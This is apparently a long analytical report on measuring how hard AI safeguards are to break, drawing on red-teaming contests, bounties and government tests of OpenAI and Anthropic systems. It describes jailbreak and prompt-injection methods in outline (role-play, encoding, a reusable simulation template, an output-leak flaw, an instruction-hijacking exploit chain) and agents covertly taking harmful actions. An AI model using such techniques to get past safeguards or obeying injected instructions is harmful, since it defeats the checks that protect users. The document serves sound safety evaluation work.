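Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), working with staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, studied a later Gray Swan competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every scenario involved prompt injection, and in most of them an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. A total of 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

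To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran these on all 13 contest models and two others. The table shows how the results depended on which model the attacks originally broke.

| Model the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
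| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model. When the researchers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded. Compared with that rate, the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 lost little effectiveness when used on other companies' models.

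Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% (about 67) worked on Opus 4.5. But the collection included the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus. If half of those worked again, fewer than 2% of the attacks from other models succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a weakness that most models share, while a weak model will fall for simple tricks. There are other possible explanations for the transfer rates. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios. If those were the easiest scenarios for every model, attacks from them would transfer well even if the attacks were unremarkable. Entrants could also adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another, which the researchers say may inflate the transfer rates. For example, if an entrant developed an attack on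 Gemini 2.5 Pro and it succeeded on both that model and Opus 4.5, it would appear in the table as an attack on Opus that transferred.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not the other way around". This is a fair rule of thumb for a single attack, but an attacker may have many. If 100 unrelated attacks each had a 2% chance of working against a strong model, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked. Real attacks resemble each other, so the true chance would be lower, but an attacker doesn't need a high transfer rate if trying another attack takes almost no time or money.

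Attackers can also develop jailbreaks on weak models to use against stronger ones, which contest entrants had little reason to do. The description of the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It gives no transfer rates, so it shows only that this kind of transfer happens.

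Similarity between models also seems to matter. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. Transfer was more likely when the jailbreak was strong and when the two models had similar internal representations of text. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer. This fits the pattern within companies in the 2025 challenge and suggests that a company's new model may be especially exposed to attacks that worked on its predecessor, unless the company has changed the safeguards.

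Both contests involved getting agents to break rules or obey planted instructions, which is a different task from extracting weapons knowledge. In the later one, Gray Swan asked companies to switch off external filters, so the transfer rates describe how models behave without the kind of classifiers that Anthropic tested in its 2024 bounty. A jailbreak that has to get past a company's classifier may transfer much less well, because another company's classifier will have different gaps.

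### Testing several models

Because of this asymmetry, the order in which a team tests models can change how much harder one appears to break than another. Suppose a strong model takes 200 hours to break from scratch and a weak one takes 20. If the team starts with the strong model, the attack will probably work on the weak one after perhaps an hour of adaptation. The team records 200 hours and 1 hour, so the strong model appears 200 times as hard to break. If the team starts with the weak model, the attack will probably fail on the strong one, and the team will have to search again. It then records 20 hours and about 200, so the strong model appears only 10 times as hard. The ratio differs twentyfold between the two orders, though the ranking is the same.

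The effect is worse for two models of equal strength, because whichever comes first gets the cost of the invention and looks stronger.

When people can switch freely between models, as they could in both contests, their hours are hard to assign to particular models. An entrant might spend an afternoon refining an attack on one model because its answers are informative, then paste the result into twelve others. The logs would show an afternoon of work on the first model and a few minutes on each of the rest.

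To reduce order effects, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different pseudonyms for each entrant and listed them alphabetically by pseudonym, so which model appeared first was effectively random. This prevents any one model from receiving everyone's first attempts, but entrants can still reuse on one model what they learned on another. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the randomisation averages over fewer people than the number of entrants suggests.

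The researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found that one person had used the same template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. On some models, successes began arriving faster at about the time entrants found templates that worked widely, so the break rate on one model rose because of a discovery that may have come from another. Over the whole contest, however, successes on each model grew roughly in line with attempts. The constant-rate model was a reasonable approximation for these fairly easy targets, perhaps because entrants reused attacks throughout.

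When a model joins a competition late, attackers already have jailbreaks from other models to try on it. o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 to the later competition at the start of the second main wave. Attack success rates for these two models are therefore not strictly comparable with those for models that were there from the start.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when contests recur. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the later competition in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round, which stops entrants from resubmitting old attacks word for word. But the simulation template worked in 21 scenarios with minimal changes, so many entrants probably return with templates that need little work. A level success rate from one round to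 the next would therefore suggest that the newer models were somewhat stronger, because they faced more known attacks.

The hours one team needs in successive tests also depend on how its methods have changed. In 2026, as The Decoder reported, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its earlier biological misuse test had taken seven hours. The similar times do not necessarily mean that safeguards had stopped improving, because the tests covered different domains and the team had presumably added to its methods in between. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks. If so, a constant number of hours would mean that safeguards were keeping pace with better-equipped attackers.

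An evaluator can remove the effect of order by running the same attacks on every model. Timm and colleagues did this for their leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of breaking four models varied more than a hundredfold, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each costing under $300. Unlike AISI's 40-fold ratio, this one compares models tested under identical conditions. But all the attacks combined known techniques, so the lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include the cost of inventing a new technique, and someone with a new one might be able to break them for less.

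## Attackers who improve with practice

Attackers learn from the target itself as well as from other models. After ten hours, someone may know which wordings a safeguard lets through and which topics trigger it, so they are more likely to find a break in the next hour than they were in the first. They may also have used up their best ideas or lost interest, which makes a break less likely.

The constant-rate model allows for neither, so it can treat the 2024 bounty's 4,720 hours as if one person had worked them all.

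### What attackers learn from failing

A failed attempt is useful if it shows the attacker what went wrong. Suppose a safeguard, like one Anthropic tested, has one classifier that checks the question and another that checks the answer. If the system blocks the question straight away, the attacker knows that the wording failed. If the answer begins to appear and then stops, the question got past the first classifier and the second caught the answer. The attacker can then keep the wording and work on getting the answer through.

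An attacker who can see which half of an attack failed may need far fewer tries. Suppose one in 20 ways of wording the question passes the first classifier, and one in 20 ways of disguising the answer passes the second. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 400 tries on average (20 × 20), while one who can see which half failed needs about 40 (20 + 20).

Campaigns often also give attackers an automated grader that tells them whether an answer is detailed enough to count. Anthropic provided one in a public demo of its classifiers in February 2025, and later acknowledged that this gave participants much quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. A real attacker unsure of instructions for a chemical weapon would have to follow them to find out whether they were right. A grader therefore makes people improve faster, so the hours per break reported for a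 campaign are fewer than someone working without one would need.

Feedback can also be wrong. In the demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. A participant who mistook a refusal for a failure might have dropped an approach that worked. In most cases people ran the grader again, and Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

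Practice stops helping when attackers run out of ideas. People usually try their most promising attacks first, so the ones left after 50 hours are less likely to work. Littlewood and colleagues' password guesser had a better chance after each failure, but only because she knew that the right password was on her list. Someone attacking a language model can't be sure that any of the attacks they have in mind will work.

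Attackers also stop for reasons that have little to do with the target's strength. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which final-year computing students attacked their university's network of 22 workstations. Some gained full control of the server sooner than they had expected, seemed disappointed that it was so easy, and stopped taking part, so their records end at the point where they were doing best.

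### A break rate that changes with time

A small change to the simplest model lets the break rate rise or fall as one person keeps working. Add up a person's break rate over their first t hours and call the total the cumulative break rate. In the simplest model this total is λt. In the new model it is

c·t^k

where c reflects how easy the target is and k describes how the attacker changes. The chance of no break in t hours is e^(−c·t^k), and the break rate at hour t is c·k·t^(k−1).

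When k = 1, the rate is constant and the model is the same as before. When k = 1.5, the rate grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times as high at hour 100 as at hour one. When k = 0.7, the rate falls, and at hour 100 it is about a quarter of what it was at hour one.

The model can convert a crowd's hours into one person's. Suppose N people who don't communicate split T hours evenly, so each works T/N hours:

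- Each person's cumulative break rate is c·(T/N)^k.
- The whole group's is N times that, or c·T^k·N^(1−k).
- One person working alone for S hours has c·S^k.

The group and the lone attacker have the same chance of a break when the last two are equal. Solving for S gives

S = T·N^(1/k − 1)

For the 2024 bounty, T is 4,720 and N is 183. If k = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3 and S is about 830 hours. If k = 0.7, the exponent is about 0.43 and S is about 44,000 hours. Both values of k are illustrative rather than drawn from data on attackers, and they show how much S depends on k.

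The table applies the rule of three to each case. The last two columns show a lone attacker's chance of success if the safeguard were as weak as the bounty's result allows at 95% confidence.

| k | Hours by one person equivalent to the bounty | Highest chance of a break in 100 hours | Highest chance of a break in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (rate falls) | 44,000 | 4% | 19% |
| 1 (rate constant) | 4,720 | 6% | 47% |
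| 1.5 (rate rises) | 830 | 12% | 98% |

The choice of k matters little for an attacker who gives up after 100 hours, but a great deal for one who works full-time for six months, or about 1,000 hours. If attackers improve with k = 1.5, the bounty results are consistent with a safeguard that the six-month attacker would almost certainly break.

Participants in a real bounty don't split the hours evenly, and an uneven split brings the lone equivalent closer to the total. If ten of the 183 worked 200 hours each and the rest shared the remaining hours, the equivalent would be about 1,150 hours for k = 1.5 and about 38,000 for k = 0.7. Readers would therefore learn more about a persistent attacker if organizers reported how the hours were spread across participants, not just the total.

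The timing of a crowd's breaks can easily give a misleading estimate of k. Suppose half of the participants have a constant break rate of one per ten hours, the other half can never succeed, and everyone stops after their first break. In the first hour, the average chance of a break is about 5%. After 20 hours, most of the capable people have succeeded and left, and the average chance among those still trying is about 1.2% per hour. The average has fallen by about three quarters even though no individual's rate has changed.

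A mixture of people with constant rates can even produce a Pareto distribution, which fitted the 2014 data on computer intrusions. In the formula for S, k must describe how one person changes, so estimating it from a mixed group would make a lone attacker look less dangerous than he is.

### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic's demo was open to anyone from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with updated classifiers, which refused far less ordinary traffic than the prototype in the 2024 bounty. Each of the eight levels required them to get a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic kept the classifiers the same throughout so that people could look for jailbreaks against a fixed system.

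On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. That is about 11 hours per person and 80 messages per hour, which suggests quick trial and error or some use of scripts. Since 339 people also passed the first level, the count seems to leave out anyone who tried it and failed.

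Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic decided that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and substantially rework the attack for some other questions. The remaining two passed all eight levels with methods that were not universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra awards for the two who had not won either of the two prizes.

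The successful strategies included role-play, prompt injection, encoding the text, and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. These were all familiar, which suggests that finding a combination that worked on every question was harder than inventing a technique.

On 9 February, Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, posted that someone had passed all eight levels after a total of about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). The final totals Anthropic gave four days later were almost the same. Either people did very little work after the post, or the final totals leave out some of the work that led to the universal jailbreak found later.

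One break is too little data to estimate the average effort-to-break precisely, even if the 3,700-hour figure is accurate. If the rate of breaks is constant and attempts are independent, a single universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

The demo also doesn't show that the updated system was weaker than the prototype. If the two had been equally hard to break, a single break in their combined 8,420 hours would have had a 44% chance of happening in the demo. Even with more breaks, the comparison would be unreliable because the campaigns used different questions and the earlier one recruited participants by application.

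### Why all four came at the end

The timing of the four successes looks like evidence that people improved. If the break rate had been constant and people had worked the same number of hours each day, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two of the seven days would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. At least one of those assumptions is probably wrong, but that doesn't have to mean people improved. They may, for example, have worked more hours on the last two days.

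People may have worked more at the end. The demo opened on a Monday, so the sixth and seventh days were a weekend, when volunteers with jobs have more time. The prizes could also have drawn in new participants or persuaded existing ones to keep going. If nobody had made a serious attempt before the prizes, the relevant period would be five days, and the chance would rise to (2/5)^4, or 2.6%. If 47% of the hours had fallen in the last two days, the chance would be about 5%. The students in Olovsson and colleagues' experiment mostly said that the points and the prize had not affected how much they did, but the $20,000 offered in the demo may have been a stronger incentive.

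The number of levels is a better explanation, because someone who has to succeed eight times is unlikely to finish early, even if they never improve. Suppose each participant passes an average of three levels per week at a constant rate, with the time for each level varying by chance. About 1.2% of participants would then pass all eight within a week, or about four out of 339, as in the demo. Each of those four would have an 86% chance of finishing in the last two days, and the chance that all of them did would be about 54%.

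This model is crude, because levels differ in difficulty and a good jailbreak may pass several at once. But it reproduces both the number and timing of successes without assuming that attackers become more skilled.

This also means that a campaign's total hours can be misleading when they are added up across people. In the same illustration, if three people work for one week each, there is a 3.5% chance that at least one of them passes all eight levels. One person who works for three weeks has a 68% chance, because she keeps the levels she has already passed. The chance of finishing rises with time even though the chance of passing the next level stays the same. A universal jailbreak built question by question would behave in the same way, so short attempts by many people would understate what one persistent person could do.

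Sharing could also have produced the cluster. If the first person to pass had told the other three how, there would be only one independent success, with a 2/7 (29%) chance of falling in the last two days. The prizes gave people a reason to keep quiet, and the four jailbreaks were probably not copies of one text, since Anthropic judged them quite differently. But hints would be enough to help someone stuck on the last level. Everyone could also see from Leike's post that passing all eight levels was possible.

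Gradual improvement alone is a weaker explanation. In the c·t^k model, if everyone starts on the first day and works equal hours, the chance that all four successes come in the last two days is only 2.5% at k = 1.5 and doesn't reach 50% until k is about 5.5. At that value, the break rate at the end of the week would be more than 20 times the rate halfway through, which is hard to attribute to practice alone.

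People very likely learned during the week, since the classifiers stayed the same and the grader told them how they were doing. But the dates of four successes aren't enough to separate the effect of that learning from the effects of the weekend, the prize and the eight-level format. Anthropic's logs might be enough, because they could show whether people who had spent longer on the demo passed the next level more quickly.

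### Measured learning curves

The best-known account of how attackers change over time comes from conventional computer security. Jonsson and Olovsson described three phases, which imply that the break rate rises while attackers learn the system and falls once they run out of familiar attacks.

A companion article on student attackers, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributed any success during the learning phase to luck. No single value of k can describe a rate that rises as attackers learn and later falls, because c·t^k gives a rate that only rises or only falls. A value of k = 1.5 might suit a beginner's first hours, and k = 0.7 might suit someone who has already tried everything familiar.

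The phases were a hypothesis the researchers formed from their experiments. The data don't establish how long a learning phase lasts, and the length would probably differ between a chatbot and a network of workstations.

The 1993 pilot shows why it is difficult to measure how long attackers spend learning and preparing. The students said they already knew about most of their attack methods, but they usually needed quite a bit of learning and preparation to use them. One student knew that a common attack existed but had to search the manuals to find out how it worked, and took much longer than most of the others. Some students reported time spent planning, while others reported only their time at the computer.

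If people leave out preparation, and most preparation happens early, the learning phase will look shorter than it was, the early break rate will look too high, and the improvement will look too small. Anthropic's query logs also leave out preparation.

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) wanted to estimate how long it takes to break into an industrial control system. They cited Jonsson's experiments as showing that a team of two amateurs needed an average of about four hours per break, but they couldn't be sure whether this meant four hours in total or four hours for each person. They settled on eight hours, "somewhat arbitrarily".

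In their model, an attacker with a tool that works against a known flaw needs about eight hours on average. Without one, each attempt to find or write a tool takes about 5.8 days. If no known flaw is usable, the attacker has to wait for or discover a new one, which takes an average of about 21 days for an expert and about 190 for a novice.

The sharp slowdown matches the idea of an innovative phase, and skill matters most once the easy options are gone. But McQueen and colleagues assumed many of the model's inputs. For example, they based the gap between experts and novices on one expert's judgment of 20 software flaws. The model shows how a falling break rate could arise, but it doesn't measure an actual decline.

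Red-teaming of language models has produced much larger datasets, though these are not learning curves either. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges from Crucible, a training site where players try, for example, to make a language model reveal a secret string.

About 2% of attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried, which the researchers took as a sign that persistence helps. It does, but it would help even if people didn't improve with practice. People made an average of about 32 attempts on each challenge, and with a constant 2% chance each time, about 47% of them would succeed within 32 attempts. The calculation is rough, because one person made 37,698 attempts and the challenges varied enormously in difficulty, but it shows that repetition alone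 could explain the 49%.

The solve times are equally ambiguous. The median time spent on a challenge was 22 minutes for people who solved it and 42 minutes for people who didn't, and 41% of users never solved anything. Attackers may run out of good ideas after the first half hour. A mixture of skilled people who succeed quickly and stop, and unskilled people who continue for a while and give up, would also produce these results.

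Mulla and colleagues measured solve times from the first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks, so someone who tried for ten minutes, slept, and succeeded in the morning would have a solve time of many hours. The operators also replaced the models behind some challenges during the 400 days the data cover, so early and late solvers of the same challenge may have attacked different models.

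Another study shows how much time-to-success figures depend on when the clock starts. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) studied a ten-day contest with 217 active teams and 11 challenges, which HackerOne ran with the training company Hack The Box in September 2025. The median time to a team's first success was 13.6 hours from the opening of the contest, but about 19 minutes from when the team first opened a challenge. Most of the difference was time before the team had started. Anthropic's demo has the same problem, because a participant who joined on the fifth day and succeeded on the sixth would appear to have needed most of a week.

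Successes in the contest came fastest in the first 48 hours and then slowed. Here too, the slowdown doesn't show that people had run out of ideas. A team could solve each challenge only once, and nearly every active team solved the easiest one, so fewer successes remained as time went on.

The contest's final challenge comes closest to a test of practice, because the best-prepared teams had already worked through most of the others. Among teams that finished with at least ten solved challenges, 58.9% solved the final one, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The gap is partly an artefact of how Bozdemir and colleagues grouped the teams, since solving the final challenge counted towards the ten. About half of the other teams also never opened it, though only one of the 46 that did (2%) solved it. The successful teams may have learned a lot from the earlier challenges, or they may have been better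 from the start. A single event can't separate these explanations, because each team appears in it only once.

To measure a real learning curve, a study would have to follow the same people for many hours against one unchanged target, record their planning as well as their messages, and compare each person's later chance of success with their earlier one. It would also need a target weak enough to produce many breaks. The later Gray Swan competition had such targets, and its roughly constant break rates fit k near 1, but those rates describe a crowd reusing templates. A safeguard that yields one break in 3,700 hours gives almost no data for estimating k, though k matters most for safeguards like this.

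## Safeguards changed while the campaign runs

Anthropic kept its classifiers unchanged during the February 2025 demo so that people could attack a fixed system. Before a launch, however, a developer often recruits people to find holes in its safeguards, then patches those holes while the attacks continue. This can make the system safer, but a single figure for the whole campaign may not describe any version that people attacked.

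### Types of patch

During a campaign, developers can retrain a classifier on attacks that got past it, or change its threshold, the score at which it blocks a message. They can also fix a bug in the software around the model, ban a tester's account, or replace the model with a newer version.

Hours spent testing the old version count as evidence about the new one only if every attack that fails on the old version would also fail on the new one. In that case, the old version was at least as easy to break, so testers who failed against it would have failed against the new one too. Otherwise, an earlier tester may have tried and discarded an attack that would work now.

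| Change | Could an attack fail before and work now? | Do earlier hours without a break still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | No, the classifier blocks everything it blocked before | Yes |
| Looser threshold | Yes | No |
| Repaired software fault | Only if the repair adds a new fault | Almost always |
| Retrained classifier | Yes, because training can change its score for any text | Partly, and it is hard to know how much |
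| New model, same classifiers | Yes, the new model may answer what the old one refused | Mostly for the classifiers |
| Banned account | No, the safeguards stay the same | Yes, but the remaining attackers are different people |

Developers have a reason to loosen thresholds as launch approaches, because a strict classifier annoys ordinary users. After the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues built improved classifiers, with recalibrated thresholds, that wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. They replayed a sample of the bounty participants' queries against both systems, and the attacks succeeded even less often against the new one. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may not be fully representative, because the participants had shaped their queries around the prototype's gaps and had not looked for gaps in the new system. In the February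 2025 demo, people attacked a system that refused far less than the prototype, and one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

A newer model can also be slightly weaker on one measure while it improves on others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for difficult biology prompts with the external classifiers switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family's three models, gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests. The difference in safe responses is small, but it is a reason not to assume that each version is at least as hard to break as the last.

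Bans affect the record differently because they change who is attacking. While testing ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI sent two days of its red-teamers' traffic through the normal enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone active on those days. A real attacker would have to open a new account and start again, perhaps several times. If organisers let banned testers carry on, the recorded hours leave out the time this takes. If they remove the testers, and the most persistent people trigger the most alarms, the break rate will fall even though the safeguards are no stronger.

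### Three versions, one average

Suppose testers break version 1 of a system after 10 hours. The developer patches it, and the testers break version 2 after 20 more. The developer patches it again, and the testers spend 6 hours on version 3 without breaking it before testing ends and the company ships it. The testers found two breaks in 36 hours, so the campaign's reported average is 18 hours per break.

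Customers will use only version 3, but the testers spent 30 of their 36 hours attacking other versions. They attacked version 3 for 6 hours without breaking it, so by the rule of three, its average time to a break is at least 2 hours, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that the average is at least 18 hours, they would need to attack it for 54 hours without breaking it.

The hours spent on versions 1 and 2 can raise the lower bound for version 3 if no patch made the system easier to break. Versions 1 and 2 would then be at least as easy to break as version 3, and the three together yielded only two breaks in 36 hours. If version 3 could be broken every 5.7 hours on average, the chance of seeing so few breaks would be at most 5%. The lower bound therefore rises from 2 hours to 5.7, which is still less than a third of the reported average. Even this bound may not hold, because retraining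 a classifier can make a system easier to break.

If versions 1 and 2 were equally strong and their break rates constant, version 2 would still take at least twice as long to break as version 1 in a third of cases. The increase from 10 to 20 hours is therefore weak evidence of steady progress, and little reason to expect version 3 to last 40.

A lack of breaks at the end of a campaign is also weak evidence that the patches worked. If developers patch after every break, the final version is unbroken almost by definition. Even if the patches did nothing and testers kept finding a break every 18 hours on average, there would still be a 72% chance of no break in the last 6 hours.

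A developer can make this worse by testing new versions until one survives. If each version lasts 2 hours on average and the developer ships the first one to last 6, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten versions will qualify by chance. Lasting 6 hours then no longer rules out a 2-hour average with 95% confidence, because the developer could try repeatedly. A reader who sees only the final test can't tell how many versions failed before it.

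### When a patch stops only the reported attack

A patch may block the exact attack that testers reported and leave similar ones untouched. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses, and testers have a 1% chance per hour of finding each one. They will find one every 10 hours on average. If the developer fixes only that weakness, nine remain, and finding another takes about 11 hours. After two such patches, it takes 12.5 hours. Both reported attacks would now fail if replayed, but finding another weakness takes only 25% longer than it did at the start.

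A broader fix can do much more. If six of the ten weaknesses share a cause and the developer removes it, four remain and the next break takes an average of 25 hours. A narrow patch can also help a lot when one weakness is much easier to find than the rest. Suppose testers have an 8% chance per hour of finding an obvious weakness and a 0.1% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. Fixing the obvious one raises the average time to the next break from 10 hours to 50. Testers have to look for new attacks to find out which situation applies, because the old attacks will fail in every case.

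OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 includes a careful example of a replay. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely impaired the model. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first internal campaign and on none after OpenAI added more protections.

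The fall from 10% to zero shows that the patch worked against this jailbreak, which was not guaranteed. It doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find another.

### What attackers keep between versions

Testers keep what they have learned when a safeguard is patched. Suppose that 8 of the 10 hours on version 1 went into learning how the classifiers fit together. The testers don't need to repeat that work on version 2, so their 20 hours there might correspond to 28 for someone starting fresh. Comparing 10 hours with 20 would therefore understate how much the patch helped. For the same reason, 6 hours by experienced testers on version 3 are stronger evidence than 6 hours by newcomers.

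This bias is opposite to the one from crediting old hours to the new version, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. How much knowledge carries over depends on the patch. Nearly everything the testers know still applies if the developer adds a few examples to a classifier's training data, but if the developer replaces the architecture, some of their knowledge is useless and may mislead them.

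Red-teamers also carry knowledge from one launch to the next. Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 before its release, and OpenAI writes that such teams don't start from scratch with each model because they have learned the company's policies and safeguards over many launches. The time they need to get past the safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how long a skilled newcomer would take, but a reasonable guide to what a persistent attacker might manage after a year of practice.

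### The 128-token flaw

Only one report in Anthropic's 2024 bounty got all ten answers past the threshold, and it relied on a deployment flaw that is hard to classify under these distinctions. An implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or very roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had detected something harmful. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not count the report as a universal jailbreak.

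Repairing the fault stops participants from seeing the extra text but leaves the model, the classifiers and the thresholds unchanged. Any attack that works after the repair would have worked before it, and the extra text, if anything, gave participants more to learn from. Strictly speaking, the repaired system is a new target, but the earlier hours still count as evidence about it. Participants may have spent some of those hours exploiting the leak instead of attacking the classifiers, but probably only a small share.

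Excluding the break, as Anthropic did, makes sense if the question is whether people could fool the classifiers on all ten questions. Nobody did, so the bound of one break per 1,570 hours holds for the classifiers. But instructions for a weapon are just as useful to an attacker if they come through a software error, so the record for the whole system is one break in 4,720 hours. With one break instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, and the bound becomes one break per 1,000 hours.

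The lower bound of 1,000 hours still applies after the fault is patched, because the repair made the system no easier to break. The break should stay in the record, since if patched breaks were dropped, any campaign with diligent engineers would end with a perfect score. The fault is also evidence about the rest of the deployment, which may contain others that nobody found.

Counting only the hours after the repair would not give a better result. Even if the repair had come halfway through, 2,360 hours without a successful break would support a bound of only about 790 hours.

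The repair therefore creates a new target, but one of the mildest kind. Anthropic's two figures measure different things, and a reader needs to know which one a developer is reporting. "No universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours" describes the classifiers and would be misleading as a description of the product.

### AISI's rounds with OpenAI in 2025

In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT agent can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. Its safeguards combined refusal training with two external checks. A fast classifier flagged biology-related content, and a slower model, the monitor, then checked whether the answer was safe to show the user.

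According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning the monitor writes before it decides. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could attack one component at a time, and it turned off account bans for the testers. The target therefore varied even between patches, and hours spent on these configurations do not count as hours spent on the full product.

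AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports four rounds of attacks and patches, and seven universal attacks, before ChatGPT agent launched. The early testing used o3, a previous model, with an older set of safeguards, and OpenAI later reproduced the seven attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Replacing a model therefore doesn't necessarily remove a weakness in the safeguards around it.

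OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to share the updated system with AISI for further testing, so AISI had not yet given its verdict on the patched version when OpenAI published the card. By September, OpenAI had handled more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. In response, it gave some classifiers extra training, corrected how the system enforced its policy, and changed product settings that had let harmful material in or out without moderation.

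According to OpenAI, AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, because the work became harder even though AISI's testers knew the system better with each round, which should have made them faster. But the published accounts don't give the hours spent on each round, so they don't show how much harder it became. They also don't describe a final round in which AISI tried and failed.

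UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the access to non-public tools and safeguard details. It refers readers to the companies' own accounts for the findings.

Sixteen other testers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, sent in 179 submissions on ChatGPT agent before its launch, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched each of the 16 or decided on manual review that its policy allowed the content. A patch changes the target, while a decision that the content was allowed only removes a break from the count. If a team spent 160 hours finding 16 breaks and the developer then ruled that 8 were allowed, the average time per break would double from 10 hours to 20 with no change to the safeguards. Each such ruling may be right, since experts disagree about where the line should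 be, but readers should know when one has been made.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, also tested the system for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some but not all of the layers, and concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested comparably. Forty hours without a full break would support an average time to a full break of at least 13 hours, if the system stayed the same for those two weeks.

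OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards. This total measures the work spent looking for faults, not the effort-to-break of any one version. Dividing it by the number of breaks would repeat the mistake in the three-version example on a much larger scale.

In July 2025, CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The fix closed one specific route, so it did not make the hours others had already spent attacking the biology safeguards less valuable.

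### AISI and CAISI's tests for Anthropic

Both government institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could use versions of the model with no protection, full protection and levels in between, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them details of the safeguards' design, records of known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores.

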